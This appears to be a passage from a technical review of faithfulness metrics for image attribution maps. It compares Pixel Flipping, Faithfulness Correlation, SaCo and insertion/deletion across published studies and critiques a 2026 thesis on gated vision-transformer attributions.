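$$\rho=\frac{\text{insertion area with the channels off}}{\text{insertion area with the channels on}}.$$

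A high $\rho$ means that the map's insertion score hardly depends on the features behind the original prediction. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels gives $\rho$ values of about 0.995, so the choice of channels matters.

The table shows results for 3,000 ImageNet photographs per model. ClipGrad is EQO modified to block any gradient step that would move an internal activation further from its value on the original image.

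| Method | VGG16: insertion | VGG16: deletion | VGG16: ρ | ResNet50: insertion | ResNet50: deletion | ResNet50: ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |

EQO's insertion scores are much higher than the others', but about 80% of each score remains without the channels that supported the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting and argue that a faithful map must control the output through the computation that the model used on the original image.

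A high $\rho$ alone wouldn't prove their point, because a network with redundant features could recognise a bird from its beak or its wings, and a map that shows the wings would still describe something real about the model. Zhang and McMillan also acknowledge that every insertion step changes the internal activations, and that $\rho$ can rank methods but provides no threshold for calling a map unfaithful. On one vision transformer, where they masked patches instead of channels, EQO's ratio was 0.453, slightly below the 0.467 of an established version of LRP for transformers.

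Their test with a black image is more convincing. They ran EQO on the image once for each of the 999 classes that the model had not predicted, with that class as the target. The masks could only blend black with the fill, yet the model predicted the target class in 94.7% of cases for VGG16 and 97.1% for ResNet50. The image contained no evidence for any class, so the pattern of the mask itself must have produced the prediction. With the strictest version of ClipGrad, the one in the table, the rate fell to 0.1% on both models.

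These insertion scores therefore come at least partly from exploiting the metric. ClipGrad scores higher than all the standard methods on ImageNet while $\rho$ stays in the normal range, which suggests that some improvement is possible without exploiting the metric.

EQO's poor deletion scores are a warning sign that is visible without inspecting the model, but subtracting deletion from insertion hides it. EQO's difference is 0.544 on VGG16 and 0.642 on ResNet50, compared with 0.351 and 0.424 for Grad-CAM. The combined score alone would still rank the exploit first, so the insertion and deletion areas need to be reported separately.

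SaCo may be open to a similar attack, though none of these studies optimised a map for it. Because the map determines SaCo's groups, an optimised map could put the most damaging combination of pixels in the top group. Each altered photograph keeps 90% of its content, which gives less scope for such patterns than a nearly empty canvas. But replacing even a tenth of the pixels greatly reduced accuracy in Rong and colleagues' experiments.

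### Explainers trained on deletion and insertion

In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train an explainer on both removal tests at once, by minimising the area under the deletion curve minus the area under the insertion curve. Their method, Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), produces a map in a single pass.

Ordinary training can't do this directly, because a ranking changes in jumps and gives no gradient to follow. AHA replaces the ranking with a gradual one. It compares the score $a_i$ of each region with evenly spaced target values $p_j$, one for each rank, and computes

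$$L_{ij}=-(a_i-p_j)^2.$$

The explainer adds random noise to these numbers, converts them to positive weights, and rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1. A region can then be, say, 70% in first place and 30% in second. These fractions define partly transparent masks, and the explainer learns from the model's outputs on the masked images.

Schinagl and colleagues expected an explainer trained at pixel level to exploit weaknesses of the particular model, so they rank square regions during training, vary the size and position of the grid, and penalise isolated peaks. These precautions limit the fine patterns a mask could use to fool the model, but they also favour compact regions.

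For one vision transformer on ImageNet, AHA's strongest competitor was TIS, which removes subsets of patches. AHA takes 0.016 seconds per image, compared with 1.17 for TIS. The table compares their scores for the difference between the two areas, where higher is better.

| Photographs | Fill | AHA | TIS | AHA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Average of black, mean colour and blur | 0.473 | 0.496 | −0.023 |
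| 5,000 selected | Blur for insertion, black for deletion | 0.716 | 0.565 | 0.151 |
| Same 5,000 | Noisy linear fill from ROAD | 0.555 | 0.543 | 0.012 |

In the last row, AHA's maps remain good when the fill changes. Schinagl and colleagues cite this as evidence that AHA's performance is not an artefact of its training objective. But on the same photographs, AHA's lead over TIS shrinks from 0.151 to 0.012, so most of the lead depends on how the test replaces pixels.

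An optional refinement adjusts the explainer by three gradient steps on the image it is explaining. This raises AHA's score in the first row to 0.527, ahead of TIS. Part of that gain may reflect a better map, but the refinement optimises the same quantities that the test measures, so the higher score doesn't independently confirm that the map is better.

A planted shortcut provides a more independent check. Schinagl and colleagues retrained the transformer on ImageNet with a small white circle in every training image of sunglasses, after which it correctly classified all sunglasses images with a circle. An explainer trained on the original model initially highlighted ordinary features of the sunglasses. Over five refinement steps that optimised deletion and insertion on the retrained model, the attribution moved to the circle, which the researchers had planted as a cause of the classification.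 They show this only in example pictures for a single class and don't measure how often it happens.

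## Studies that measure how far the metrics agree

The four-patch image shows that the metrics can rank maps differently, but not how often they do so with trained networks. Several research groups have measured this by running different metrics on the same maps. Some take the maps that one attribution method produces for many images and check whether those that score well on one metric also score well on another. Others average each method's scores over all images and check whether two metrics rank the methods in the same order. These two comparisons can give very different answers, so readers need to know which one a reported correlation refers to.

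### Reliability measures from psychological testing

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their measures from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. Psychologists can't compare a personality test with a person's true personality, but they can check whether its results are consistent, and an inconsistent test can't be accurate. In the analogy, the network is the person, each attribution method is one test in a battery, the metric does the scoring, and each image is a different examiner. This gives three measures:

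- Inter-rater reliability: whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. Krippendorff's alpha measures this, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones.
- Inter-method reliability: whether different methods score well on the same images. This is the average Spearman correlation between the methods' scores on one metric.
- Internal consistency: whether two metrics give similar results for one method's maps. This is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores over all images.

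The experiment used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and a convolutional network with 86% accuracy. The attribution methods were plain gradients, gradient × input, a version of SHAP built on DeepLIFT, and deep Taylor decomposition, which is related to LRP. Tomsett and colleagues added an edge detector as a control, since its output does not depend on the model.

They scored the maps with Pixel Flipping in both removal orders, stopping after 100 of the 1,024 pixels. Their other metric, a single-pixel correlation, is Faithfulness Correlation with $n=1$, estimated from 100 pixels per image. The study predates SaCo, so it does not include that metric.

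No metric ranked the methods consistently from image to image, so the method with the best average score can easily score worse than another on a given image. Alpha was 0.37 for Pixel Flipping with the most relevant pixels flipped first, 0.23 with the least relevant flipped first, and 0.04 for the single-pixel correlation, all without the edge detector and with the mean colour as the fill. Including the edge detector raised the best value to 0.48, well below the 0.65 under which researchers often call ratings unreliable.

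Low alpha values don't make the averages unreliable, however. Another psychometric result, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates the reliability of a ranking averaged over $k$ images as

$$\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}.$$

For an alpha of 0.04, this gives 0.81 with 100 images and 0.98 with 1,000. A large benchmark can therefore rank methods stably even when the metric's rankings on single images are close to random. Tomsett and colleagues' averages had very narrow confidence intervals. The low alphas matter most to someone judging a single map, such as a doctor looking at one scan.

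### Correlations across images

The next table gives the internal consistency results. A lower AOPC is better when the least relevant pixels are flipped first, so the signs are adjusted to make a positive number always mean agreement.

| Scores compared | Plain gradient | Gradient × input | SHAP | Deep Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation and Pixel Flipping, most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
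| Single-pixel correlation and Pixel Flipping, least relevant first | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Pixel Flipping, most relevant first and least relevant first | −0.28 | −0.53 | −0.77 | −0.16 |
| Pixel Flipping, most relevant first, mean colour and random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

Tomsett and colleagues describe the second row as slight anti-correlation, but it shows weak agreement once the direction of the scores is taken into account. In the third row, the images on which SHAP's maps did best in one removal order were mostly those on which they did worst in the other.

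This could happen even if the two orders agree about the quality of the maps, because the output for some images collapses whichever pixels are replaced. On these images, every map gets a high AOPC in both orders, which counts as good when the most relevant pixels are replaced first and bad when the least relevant are replaced first. Correlations across images therefore reflect differences between images as well as differences between maps. With the most relevant pixels first, different methods' scores had average correlations between 0.47 and 0.67, which suggests that the images matter a great deal. Subtracting each image's score for a random removal order before computing the correlations would remove much of this effect.

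Gevaert and colleagues repeated the analysis with 14 attribution methods and eight image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Their metrics include Deletion, which is Pixel Flipping limited to 15% of the pixels, and Sensitivity-n, which for a fixed $n$ is nearly the same as Faithfulness Correlation. They computed Spearman correlations between metrics across images and averaged them over methods. Most pairs of metrics correlated weakly, and the pattern was similar on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

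An exception was a strong negative correlation between the two removal orders. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that the orders contain largely the same information and that a benchmark needs only one of them. They don't specify whether they correlated the raw areas or first converted the scores so that higher was always better. If they used the raw areas, the negative correlation means that the orders agree, since a low area is good in one and a high area is good in the other. If they converted the scores, it means that the orders disagree, as in Tomsett and colleagues' results. In either case, a correlation across images doesn't justify using only one order, because fragile images can make two scores correlate strongly even when one score ranks the methods in the reverse of the other.

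On ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues found correlations between 0.75 and 0.87 among Deletion scores that used a constant colour, a blur or random values as the fill, so they recommend choosing one fill instead of testing many. These correlations show that the images kept much the same order when the fill changed, but the ranking of the attribution methods may still have changed.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether ranking images by SaCo gives a similar order to ranking them by each of the four cumulative metrics from their test of random maps. They calculated the rank correlations between metrics separately for each attribution method, then averaged them over all methods, models and datasets. SaCo's correlations with the four metrics were between 0.18 and 0.22, while those metrics had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another. They conclude that SaCo captures something the older metrics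 miss and that the older metrics overlap.

SaCo with five groups and SaCo with ten have a correlation of only 0.61, so a correlation near 1 was unlikely. But 0.2 is far below 0.61, so the number of groups can't account for most of the difference. A correlation of 0.48 is arguably low, because three of the four metrics remove the most relevant pixels first in steps of 10%. They therefore test the same altered images and differ only in whether they record accuracy, probability or its logarithm.

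The comparison omitted Faithfulness Correlation, which would have been the most informative metric to add because it uses attribution sizes, as SaCo does, but removes random sets. Without it, it is unclear from these numbers whether SaCo differs from the other metrics because it removes groups separately or because it takes attribution sizes into account.

### Rankings averaged over many images

Averaging makes a ranking more stable, but two metrics can still produce stable rankings that contradict each other, as the two removal orders did in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient × input had the best average with the mean colour as the fill, and SHAP had the best with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector, which does not use the model, and deep Taylor decomposition had the best averages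 with either fill, and gradient × input had the worst.

Wu and colleagues found an even clearer reversal. On all three of their datasets, Integrated Gradients was the best of ten methods on the three metrics that remove the most relevant pixels first, and the worst when they reversed the order. On ImageNet, it ranked seventh under SaCo, and TransMM ranked first. Wu and colleagues treat the reversal as an inconsistency that SaCo avoids, but the two orders test different claims. Integrated Gradients also tends to produce scattered maps, and removing scattered pixels would lower the output quickly in either order. Whatever the cause, Pixel Flipping and SaCo favoured different methods, and chance is an unlikely explanation because the results are averages over whole datasets.

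Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest early comparison of metrics by average score in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*. They compared 14 metrics, including six for faithfulness, among them Pixel Flipping and Faithfulness Correlation. They scored maps from nine attribution methods and three dummy methods: random numbers, an edge detector, and a blob in the centre of every image. They tested two convolutional networks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and one on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each pair of metrics, they used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly the two metrics ranked the methods by average score.

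When removed pixels were replaced with black, no pair of faithfulness metrics had a significant correlation on every model and dataset. On ImageNet, Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate agreed most, with a tau of 0.82 for one network and 0.73 for the other. This makes sense, since both correlate attributions with score drops. On CIFAR-10, Pixel Flipping had a tau of 0.79 with Selectivity, a version of Pixel Flipping that removes square patches.

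The lack of significance is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because two metrics could agree moderately well and still fail the test. With 12 methods, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.22 when two rankings are unrelated. Six metrics form 15 pairs, and after Stassin and colleagues' correction for multiple comparisons, the strongest pair needs a tau of roughly 0.65 to count as significant.

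Stassin and colleagues also ranked the methods with black, white, random and uniform fills and compared the rankings for each metric. Tau was always above 0.85 for Selectivity but sometimes below 0.2 for Pixel Flipping, where changing the fill could reorder the methods almost completely. This is compatible with the high correlations reported by Gevaert and colleagues, which compare images and not methods. But it is evidence against their advice to settle on one fill, and Stassin and colleagues recommend using several. Removing patches instead of pixels also seems to help, although they didn't set out to test that.

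No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three dummies at the bottom, and Pixel Flipping and Selectivity ranked the random maps highly on one of the network types. Stassin and colleagues also found that gradient-based methods, whose maps highlight scattered pixels, usually scored better than the others. They suggest using these metrics only to compare methods that produce similar kinds of map.

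Barr and colleagues studied tabular data instead of images and used none of the three metrics in this report. They explained small networks and logistic regression models on five datasets, using three attribution methods, each with four reference points, and also included a set of random explanations. One of their metrics, ablation, alters inputs in order of importance and measures how fast the model's performance falls, much as Pixel Flipping does. Another is the top-$k$ test from their spam example. The last compares the overall shape of a set of explanations with that of the other sets.

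Barr and colleagues report little consensus among the metrics, and their rank correlations show differences even between ablation and the top-$k$ metric. But on each of the five datasets, these two metrics gave the same top three explanations in the same order, and only the shape metric gave a different top three. The shape metric gives higher scores to explanations that resemble the rest, and Barr and colleagues acknowledge that it has no built-in notion of faithfulness. Much of the disagreement about the best explanations therefore comes from a metric that doesn't test faithfulness.

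They also tested the metrics on a logistic regression model, whose correct explanations they knew. They shuffled a growing share of the explanations between examples, which should lower the scores steadily, but this happened only with ablation.

### Stronger agreement in some recent benchmarks

Two newer benchmarks include both Pixel Flipping and Faithfulness Correlation. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) evaluated 17 attribution methods with 20 metrics on photographs, retina scans, satellite images and three-dimensional data. For each method, they checked whether its ranks under the different metrics were more similar than random ranks would be.

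Klein and colleagues found that agreement between the metrics depended on the attribution method. The metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for Expected Gradients (also called GradientSHAP) and two SHAP variants, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM. About 10% of cases would count as agreement by chance. These shares cover robustness and complexity metrics as well as faithfulness metrics. In one set-up that the paper shows in detail, the faithfulness metrics gave LIME similar ranks but disagreed strongly about Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. The amount of disagreement hardly varied with the model or the dataset. The paper recommends reporting the spread of a method's ranks along with the average.

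*DocXEval* provides the strongest evidence of agreement. It tested 13 attribution methods on eight document datasets and four models, two of which read only text. For each dataset and model, it ranked the methods by their average score on each metric and calculated Spearman correlations between the rankings. AOPC, Faithfulness Correlation, Faithfulness Estimate, sufficiency and the area between the two removal curves all correlated strongly with one another. Infidelity and a test of whether the output changes monotonically did not correlate strongly with the rest.

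Several features of the experiment may explain why these metrics agreed when others hadn't. The researchers removed whole words and patches of 16 by 16 pixels rather than single pixels, and chose the fills that disturbed the models least. They ran Faithfulness Correlation with sets of 20%, 40% and 60% of the input, and the rankings were similar at all three sizes. Sets this large remove redundant parts together far more often than small sets do. The attribution methods also differed a lot in quality. The simplest gradient methods ranked near the bottom on most metrics, and a few clearly bad methods are enough to raise a rank correlation.

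Some of the agreement could reflect a shared bias, because all the metrics that replace inputs with a fixed fill used the same fill, as did occlusion, the method that ranked best overall. Metrics with nearly the same formula didn't always agree closely, presumably because their implementations differ in ways that affect the ranking. Sensitivity-n, for example, correlated only moderately with the other faithfulness metrics, at around 0.5 to 0.65.

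It isn't clear how far this result extends to photographs. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (a 2025 survey) reports that rankings from ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually differ, although all four remove or restore pixels cumulatively. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers, including both convolutional networks and transformers. Of the three metrics compared in this report, it used only Faithfulness Correlation, which barely distinguished between the methods. When a metric's scores for different methods are that close, its ranking is mostly noise and can match another metric's only by luck.

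Agreement between metrics also doesn't show that they are useful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and a version of Faithfulness Correlation were all poor predictors of how much attribution maps helped in practice. The metrics may still measure faithfulness correctly, since a map can be faithful without being helpful, but a good score is weak evidence that a map will help.

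### One metric in many settings

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses only Pixel Flipping and varies the networks, datasets and removal order. Its benchmark, Meta-Rank, compares eight attribution methods on six convolutional networks and four datasets (satellite images, food, ImageNet and scenes). The study doesn't use every network on every dataset, so there are 26 test cases, counting both removal orders.

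A Spearman correlation above 0.8 between two rankings of attribution methods counted as strong. When only the network changed, 2 of 18 comparisons reached that level. LRP, for example, was the worst method for one network on ImageNet but did much better for two others. When only the dataset changed, 5 of 18 comparisons reached it, and when only the removal order changed, none of 9 did.

The threshold is strict for a ranking of eight methods, since moving one method from first place to fifth lowers the correlation to 0.76. Some of the changes in rank may also be correct, because an attribution method can describe one network well and another badly, and a good metric should then rank it differently. Changes between removal orders are harder to justify this way, because the network and the maps stay the same.

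Rankings were much steadier along a single training run. When Duan and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on satellite images after 50, 100, 150 and 200 rounds of training, the order of the methods hardly changed, especially between rounds 100 and 200. This suggests that the differences between networks and datasets are systematic and not just noise.

They also tested whether ROAD, with its less conspicuous fill, makes rankings more consistent. They ran both removal orders on two cases with different networks and datasets. None of the correlations between the four rankings was strong, so ROAD did no better than plain removal. The test is small, with only four rankings of eight methods, but it shows that ROAD's better results on CIFAR-10 don't always carry over to other settings.

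Duan and colleagues' answer is to combine all 26 rankings into one. For each pair of methods $p$ and $q$, they calculate the share $P_{pq}$ of test cases in which $p$ beats $q$, and then look for scores $\kappa$ that satisfy

$$\kappa_p-\kappa_q=\log\frac{P_{pq}}{1-P_{pq}}.$$

Eight methods give 28 such equations, so the eight scores can usually satisfy them only approximately. Gradient × input scored highest with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. Plain gradients, LRP and guided backpropagation scored between −0.05 and −0.26. Guided Grad-CAM scored −0.97, and deconvolution came last with −3.97, although it had beaten plain gradients in Samek and colleagues' original AOPC experiments.

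The gap between the top two methods corresponds to winning about 56% of the test cases, little better than chance. The combined score also doesn't show why a result is close. If one method beats another in all 13 cases with the most relevant pixels first and loses in all 13 with the order reversed, their log-odds are 0, the same as for two methods that win at random. A reader who cares about only one order would miss a consistent difference.

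The choice of cases also affects the result. Satellite images account for 10 of the 26, and there are no transformers. Duan and colleagues expect the bias from replaced pixels to partly cancel out over a varied set of cases, but it won't if it favours the same methods, such as those with scattered maps, in every case. Someone explaining a particular network needs the ranking for that network, which the leaderboard doesn't give.

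### Single images and averages

Low agreement between metrics on single images is well established. Studies have found it with a small convolutional network, on eight image datasets and with three vision transformers, using several combinations of metrics. One metric's score is therefore not enough for a developer to decide whether a particular map can be trusted, and a second metric can't be expected to confirm it. It is still unclear how much of the low correlation reflects disagreement about maps, because most of these studies compared images for one method at a time and didn't correct for fragile images.

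Results averaged over many images are mixed. Pixel Flipping and Faithfulness Correlation agreed strongly on documents, but Stassin and colleagues found no consistent relationship between them on photographs. The studies differ in the size of the removed units, the values used to replace them, the number of pixels removed at once and the range of attribution methods, and any of these could explain the different results. Running both metrics on the same photographs, first removing single pixels and then patches, would test whether the size of the removed units is responsible, which is one of the likelier explanations.

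There is even less evidence about SaCo. Wu and colleagues report correlations at the level of images, and they compare SaCo's averages only with those of metrics that remove pixels cumulatively. None of these studies compares SaCo with Faithfulness Correlation, either at the level of images or on averages.

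## A 2026 study that used all three metrics

*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, a master's thesis at TU Wien (Šula, 2026), used Pixel Flipping, Faithfulness Correlation and SaCo together to develop an attribution method. The metrics helped Šula choose which version of the method to keep, which layers of the network it should use and how strongly it should act, so the thesis shows how disagreements between the metrics affect design decisions. A 2026 workshop paper, *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating*, presents the same approach with different settings.

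The method adjusts TransMM's maps with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the model's internal activations into a long list of features, few of them active at once. For each patch, it multiplies every feature's activation by the gradient for the explained class, adds up the products and rescales the total to a score $s$, which is 0 for a typical patch. It then multiplies the attention to that patch in TransMM's calculation by a gate,

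$$w=c^{\tanh(\kappa s)},$$

which lies between $1/c$ and $c$. The model itself doesn't change. A patch with $s=1$ gets a gate of about 20 with the settings Šula chose for chest X-rays, 2.9 for ImageNet and only 1.3 for endoscopy. The method applies such gates in three layers, so their effects can compound.

### Running the metrics on patches

Šula tested the method on three sets of images:

- COVID-QU-Ex contains chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19, patients with other pneumonia and healthy people. The classifier is a vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels and an accuracy of 95.4%.
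- Hyperkvasir contains endoscopy images, which a transformer of the same design sorts into six anatomical landmarks.
- For ImageNet, Šula used 10,000 photographs and a CLIP model, which learned to match images with captions. Its patches measure 32 by 32 pixels.

All three metrics removed whole patches by replacing them with the image's mean value. Pixel Flipping removed one patch at a time, SaCo removed equal-sized groups, and Faithfulness Correlation removed random sets of 20 patches and recorded the change in the logit. The thesis doesn't give the number of SaCo groups, although that number can change which method ranks first.

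Working with patches suits this comparison because both maps have one score per patch, so neither can gain from scattering its top scores over single pixels. Either map could still gain from scattering them over separate patches.

Faithfulness Correlation removes 20 patches at a time, whatever the model. At the usual image size of 224 by 224 pixels, the medical models use 196 patches and the CLIP model uses 49, so the metric removes 10% of a medical image but 41% of an ImageNet photograph. By the formula for redundant pairs, the best-scoring map gives each patch in a pair 10% of their joint effect on medical images and 40% on ImageNet. The metric is therefore closer to a test of occlusion on the medical images and closer to a test of Shapley values on ImageNet.

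### The test results

The table compares TransMM with the gated maps and with a control that scrambles the link between features and gradients. Daggers mark significant differences from TransMM (††† for p < 0.001, †† for p < 0.01, † for p < 0.05).

| Images | Map | SaCo | Faithfulness Correlation | Pixel Flipping area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | TransMM | 0.459 | 0.309 | 93.17 |
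| | Gated | 0.507 ††† | 0.442 ††† | 83.06 ††† |
| | Scrambled | 0.434 ††† | 0.319 †† | 96.66 ††† |
| Endoscopy | TransMM | 0.504 | 0.479 | 94.50 |
| | Gated | 0.656 ††† | 0.525 ††† | 92.82 |
| | Scrambled | 0.567 †† | 0.480 | 95.44 |
| ImageNet | TransMM | 0.250 | 0.314 | 8.83 |
| | Gated | 0.337 ††† | 0.358 ††† | 8.52 † |
| | Scrambled | 0.242 | 0.250 ††† | 9.70 ††† |

The gated maps have the best average in all nine comparisons. They improve on TransMM by 10.5% to 34.8% on SaCo, 9.7% to 43.0% on Faithfulness Correlation and 1.8% to 10.8% on Pixel Flipping. The significance test treats the two sets of scores as if they came from different images. Comparing the maps image by image would have removed much of the variation between images, so the small Pixel Flipping gain on endoscopy might be real.

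These percentages can't be compared across metrics. A random map scores zero on average under SaCo and Faithfulness Correlation, but no map can bring the Pixel Flipping area to zero, because the original image and the first few altered ones always add to it. Areas as large as 94.50 suggest that Šula added up the outputs but left out the division by the number of patches in the thesis's formula. After dividing by the 196 patches, the X-ray result is a fall from 0.475 to 0.424. If the best possible patch order gave an area of 0.40, the 10.8% gain would be about two-thirds of the achievable improvement.

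Percentages can also mislead within one metric. SaCo rose by 0.152 on endoscopy and 0.087 on ImageNet, but the ImageNet gain is larger as a percentage because TransMM started from a lower score there.

Šula describes the gains as large on SaCo and Faithfulness Correlation and modest on Pixel Flipping across all three datasets, but on the X-rays Pixel Flipping improved slightly more than SaCo, even in percent. Šula's explanation is that TransMM already finds the most important patches, which dominate Pixel Flipping, while the gates mainly correct patches of middling importance. This is plausible for endoscopy and ImageNet. It could be checked by comparing each patch's gate with its original attribution, but Šula leaves that to future work. The explanation also assumes that SaCo weights all parts of the map evenly, whereas the groups with extreme attributions can carry most of the weight.

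### Where the metrics pointed to different choices

Šula compared the full method with a version that used only gradients and another that used only activations. The full method did best overall, and Šula concluded that a faithful map needs both. But on endoscopy images, the gradient-only version scored higher than the full method on SaCo. A researcher who used only SaCo and those images would have chosen the gradient-only version and concluded that a faithful map doesn't need both.

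The metrics also gave different results for the scrambled control. On X-rays, it improved Faithfulness Correlation slightly but worsened SaCo and Pixel Flipping. On endoscopy, it raised SaCo by 0.063, about 40% of the gain with unscrambled features, and left the other two almost unchanged. Šula suggests that sparse features remove some noise even when they have lost their meaning. The scrambled gates may also have changed the gaps between attributions, which would alter SaCo's weights without making the map more accurate.

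The clearest conflict is about gate strength. *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* tested different values of the gate's base, which seems to play the same role as $c$, on ImageNet validation images.

| Metric | Base 2 | Base 5 | Base 10 | Base 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaCo | 0.340 | 0.384 | 0.409 | 0.426 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.321 | 0.352 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
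| Pixel Flipping area (lower is better) | 8.149 | 8.139 | 8.305 | 8.515 |

SaCo is best with a base of 20, Faithfulness Correlation does not distinguish between 10 and 20, and Pixel Flipping is best at 5, but only 0.01 better than at 2. The workshop paper uses 5 for ImageNet and 10 for the medical images.

One reading is that stronger gates change the sizes of the attributions more than they improve their order. Pixel Flipping depends only on the order, so better sizes would not improve its score, and the score would get worse if a strong gate ranked a few patches too high.

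The thesis's sweep makes this reading less certain. With different layers and $\kappa=0.5$, raising $c$ from 10 to 50 on ImageNet increased the SaCo gain over TransMM from 40% to 51% and the Pixel Flipping gain from 3.9% to 6.2%, but reduced the Faithfulness Correlation gain from 11.7% to 3.5%. The order of the attributions seems to have improved while their sizes became too extreme to match the score drops. In the other sweep, strong gates did worse on Pixel Flipping instead.

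SaCo rose with gate strength both times. The maps may have improved, but SaCo could also have risen because it can reward stretching. A simple experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the gated map's order, replacing its values with TransMM's sorted attribution values, and recalculating SaCo. Any remaining gain would come from the order alone.

Sampling noise may explain some of these differences. Šula used 500 validation images per setting for ImageNet. Judging by the spread of the test scores, an average Pixel Flipping area over 500 images has a standard error of about 0.4. If the workshop paper used a similar number of images, that error is as large as the whole range in the table above. Testing every setting on the same images cancels part of the error, but a lead of 0.01 is still not evidence that one setting is better.

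The same caution applies to the choice of layers. On endoscopy, SaCo peaked at layer 4 in the thesis, while Faithfulness Correlation peaked at layer 6 in the workshop paper. But layers 6 and 4 were practically tied on Faithfulness Correlation, at 0.515 and 0.509. On ImageNet, the workshop paper's best single layers for Faithfulness Correlation were 6, 5 and 8, but it selected layers 3, 4 and 9 based on all three metrics together. That combination scored 0.360 on Faithfulness Correlation, compared with 0.336 for layer 6 alone, so choosing layers by their individual scores would have missed it.

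### How far the gains can be trusted

Šula chose the layers and gates using the same three metrics as in the final evaluation. That evaluation used new images, which guards against settings that suit only the validation images, but the settings may still favor these metrics or the mean fill. TransMM had no comparable tuning. The problem isn't unique to this thesis, since *FocusViT*, another attribution method for vision transformers, also uses faithfulness on validation data to decide how to combine layers.

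A second fill would have been a useful check. *Back to the Baseline* scored 6,000 explanations of a vision transformer with nine fills and found that the deletion ranking of attribution methods was as unreliable as on a convolutional network. The insertion ranking was more stable than the deletion ranking, but less stable than it was on the convolutional network. Šula compares two closely related maps, so the choice of fill may matter less than it does when ranking unrelated methods, but nobody has tested this.

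The project's web page, *Feature-Gradient Attribution* (2025), lists the same TransMM scores for endoscopy as the thesis, but different scores for the gated maps. They score 0.727 on SaCo and 0.550 on Faithfulness Correlation, compared with 0.656 and 0.525 in the thesis. Their Pixel Flipping area is slightly worse, at 93.31 instead of 92.82. The headline SaCo gain over TransMM is therefore 44.3% on the web page and 30.3% in the thesis.

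TransMM is also the only published method in the thesis's test, so the results show that the gates improve TransMM on these metrics, but not that the gated maps beat other methods. The scrambled control also leaves open whether the gates need the autoencoder. The workshop paper shows algebraically that the score behind each gate equals the gradient multiplied by the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. Multiplying the gradient by the original activations might produce similar gates without an autoencoder, so it would be a harder comparison than scrambled features.

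Šula also examined the 100 photographs with the largest combined improvement across the metrics. In some, the gates suppressed watermarks, and Šula says this probably kept the model from exploiting them. But the gates change only the map, and a faithful map should highlight a watermark if the model relied on it. Only removing the watermark from the photograph would show whether the model did. In one photograph where the scores fell, the gates had suppressed a giant panda's fur.

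### What other recent papers report

Few other papers on vision transformers from 2025 and 2026 report both SaCo and a deletion curve, so it's hard to check Šula's results against other work. Deletion and insertion remain the usual metrics. For example, *SAP-ViT* (2026), a medical image classifier that builds its attribution map into the prediction, reports the area under each curve and the difference between the two.

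*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three measures. Its method, CAAP, inserts a patch's internal activations into the model's run on a blank image and records the score for the explained class. The paper compares CAAP with ten other methods, including Libra IxG+, which uses the gradient correction developed for transformers in *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2025). In three of the seven comparisons, the method that scores best on deletion is not the one that scores best on insertion.

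| Model and images | Best deletion area | Best insertion area | Best difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3, ImageNet | CAAP (31.56) | Libra IxG+ (69.49) | Libra IxG+ (35.77) |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-Hard | CAAP (10.37) | RISE (34.82) | RISE (23.13) |
| ViT-B/16, Food-101 | ViT-CX (37.62) | CAAP (71.50) | CAAP (32.39) |

Some of these leads are small. On Food-101, the margins of error overlap for both tests, and on DeiT3, Grad-CAM's deletion area of 31.81 is almost the same as CAAP's. CAAP came only fifth of the eleven methods on insertion for DeiT3. The insertion and deletion results conflict most for RISE on a large CLIP model. Its insertion area of 75.83 practically tied with CAAP's 75.88 for first place, but its deletion area of 52.57 was ninth, far behind CAAP's 34.35.

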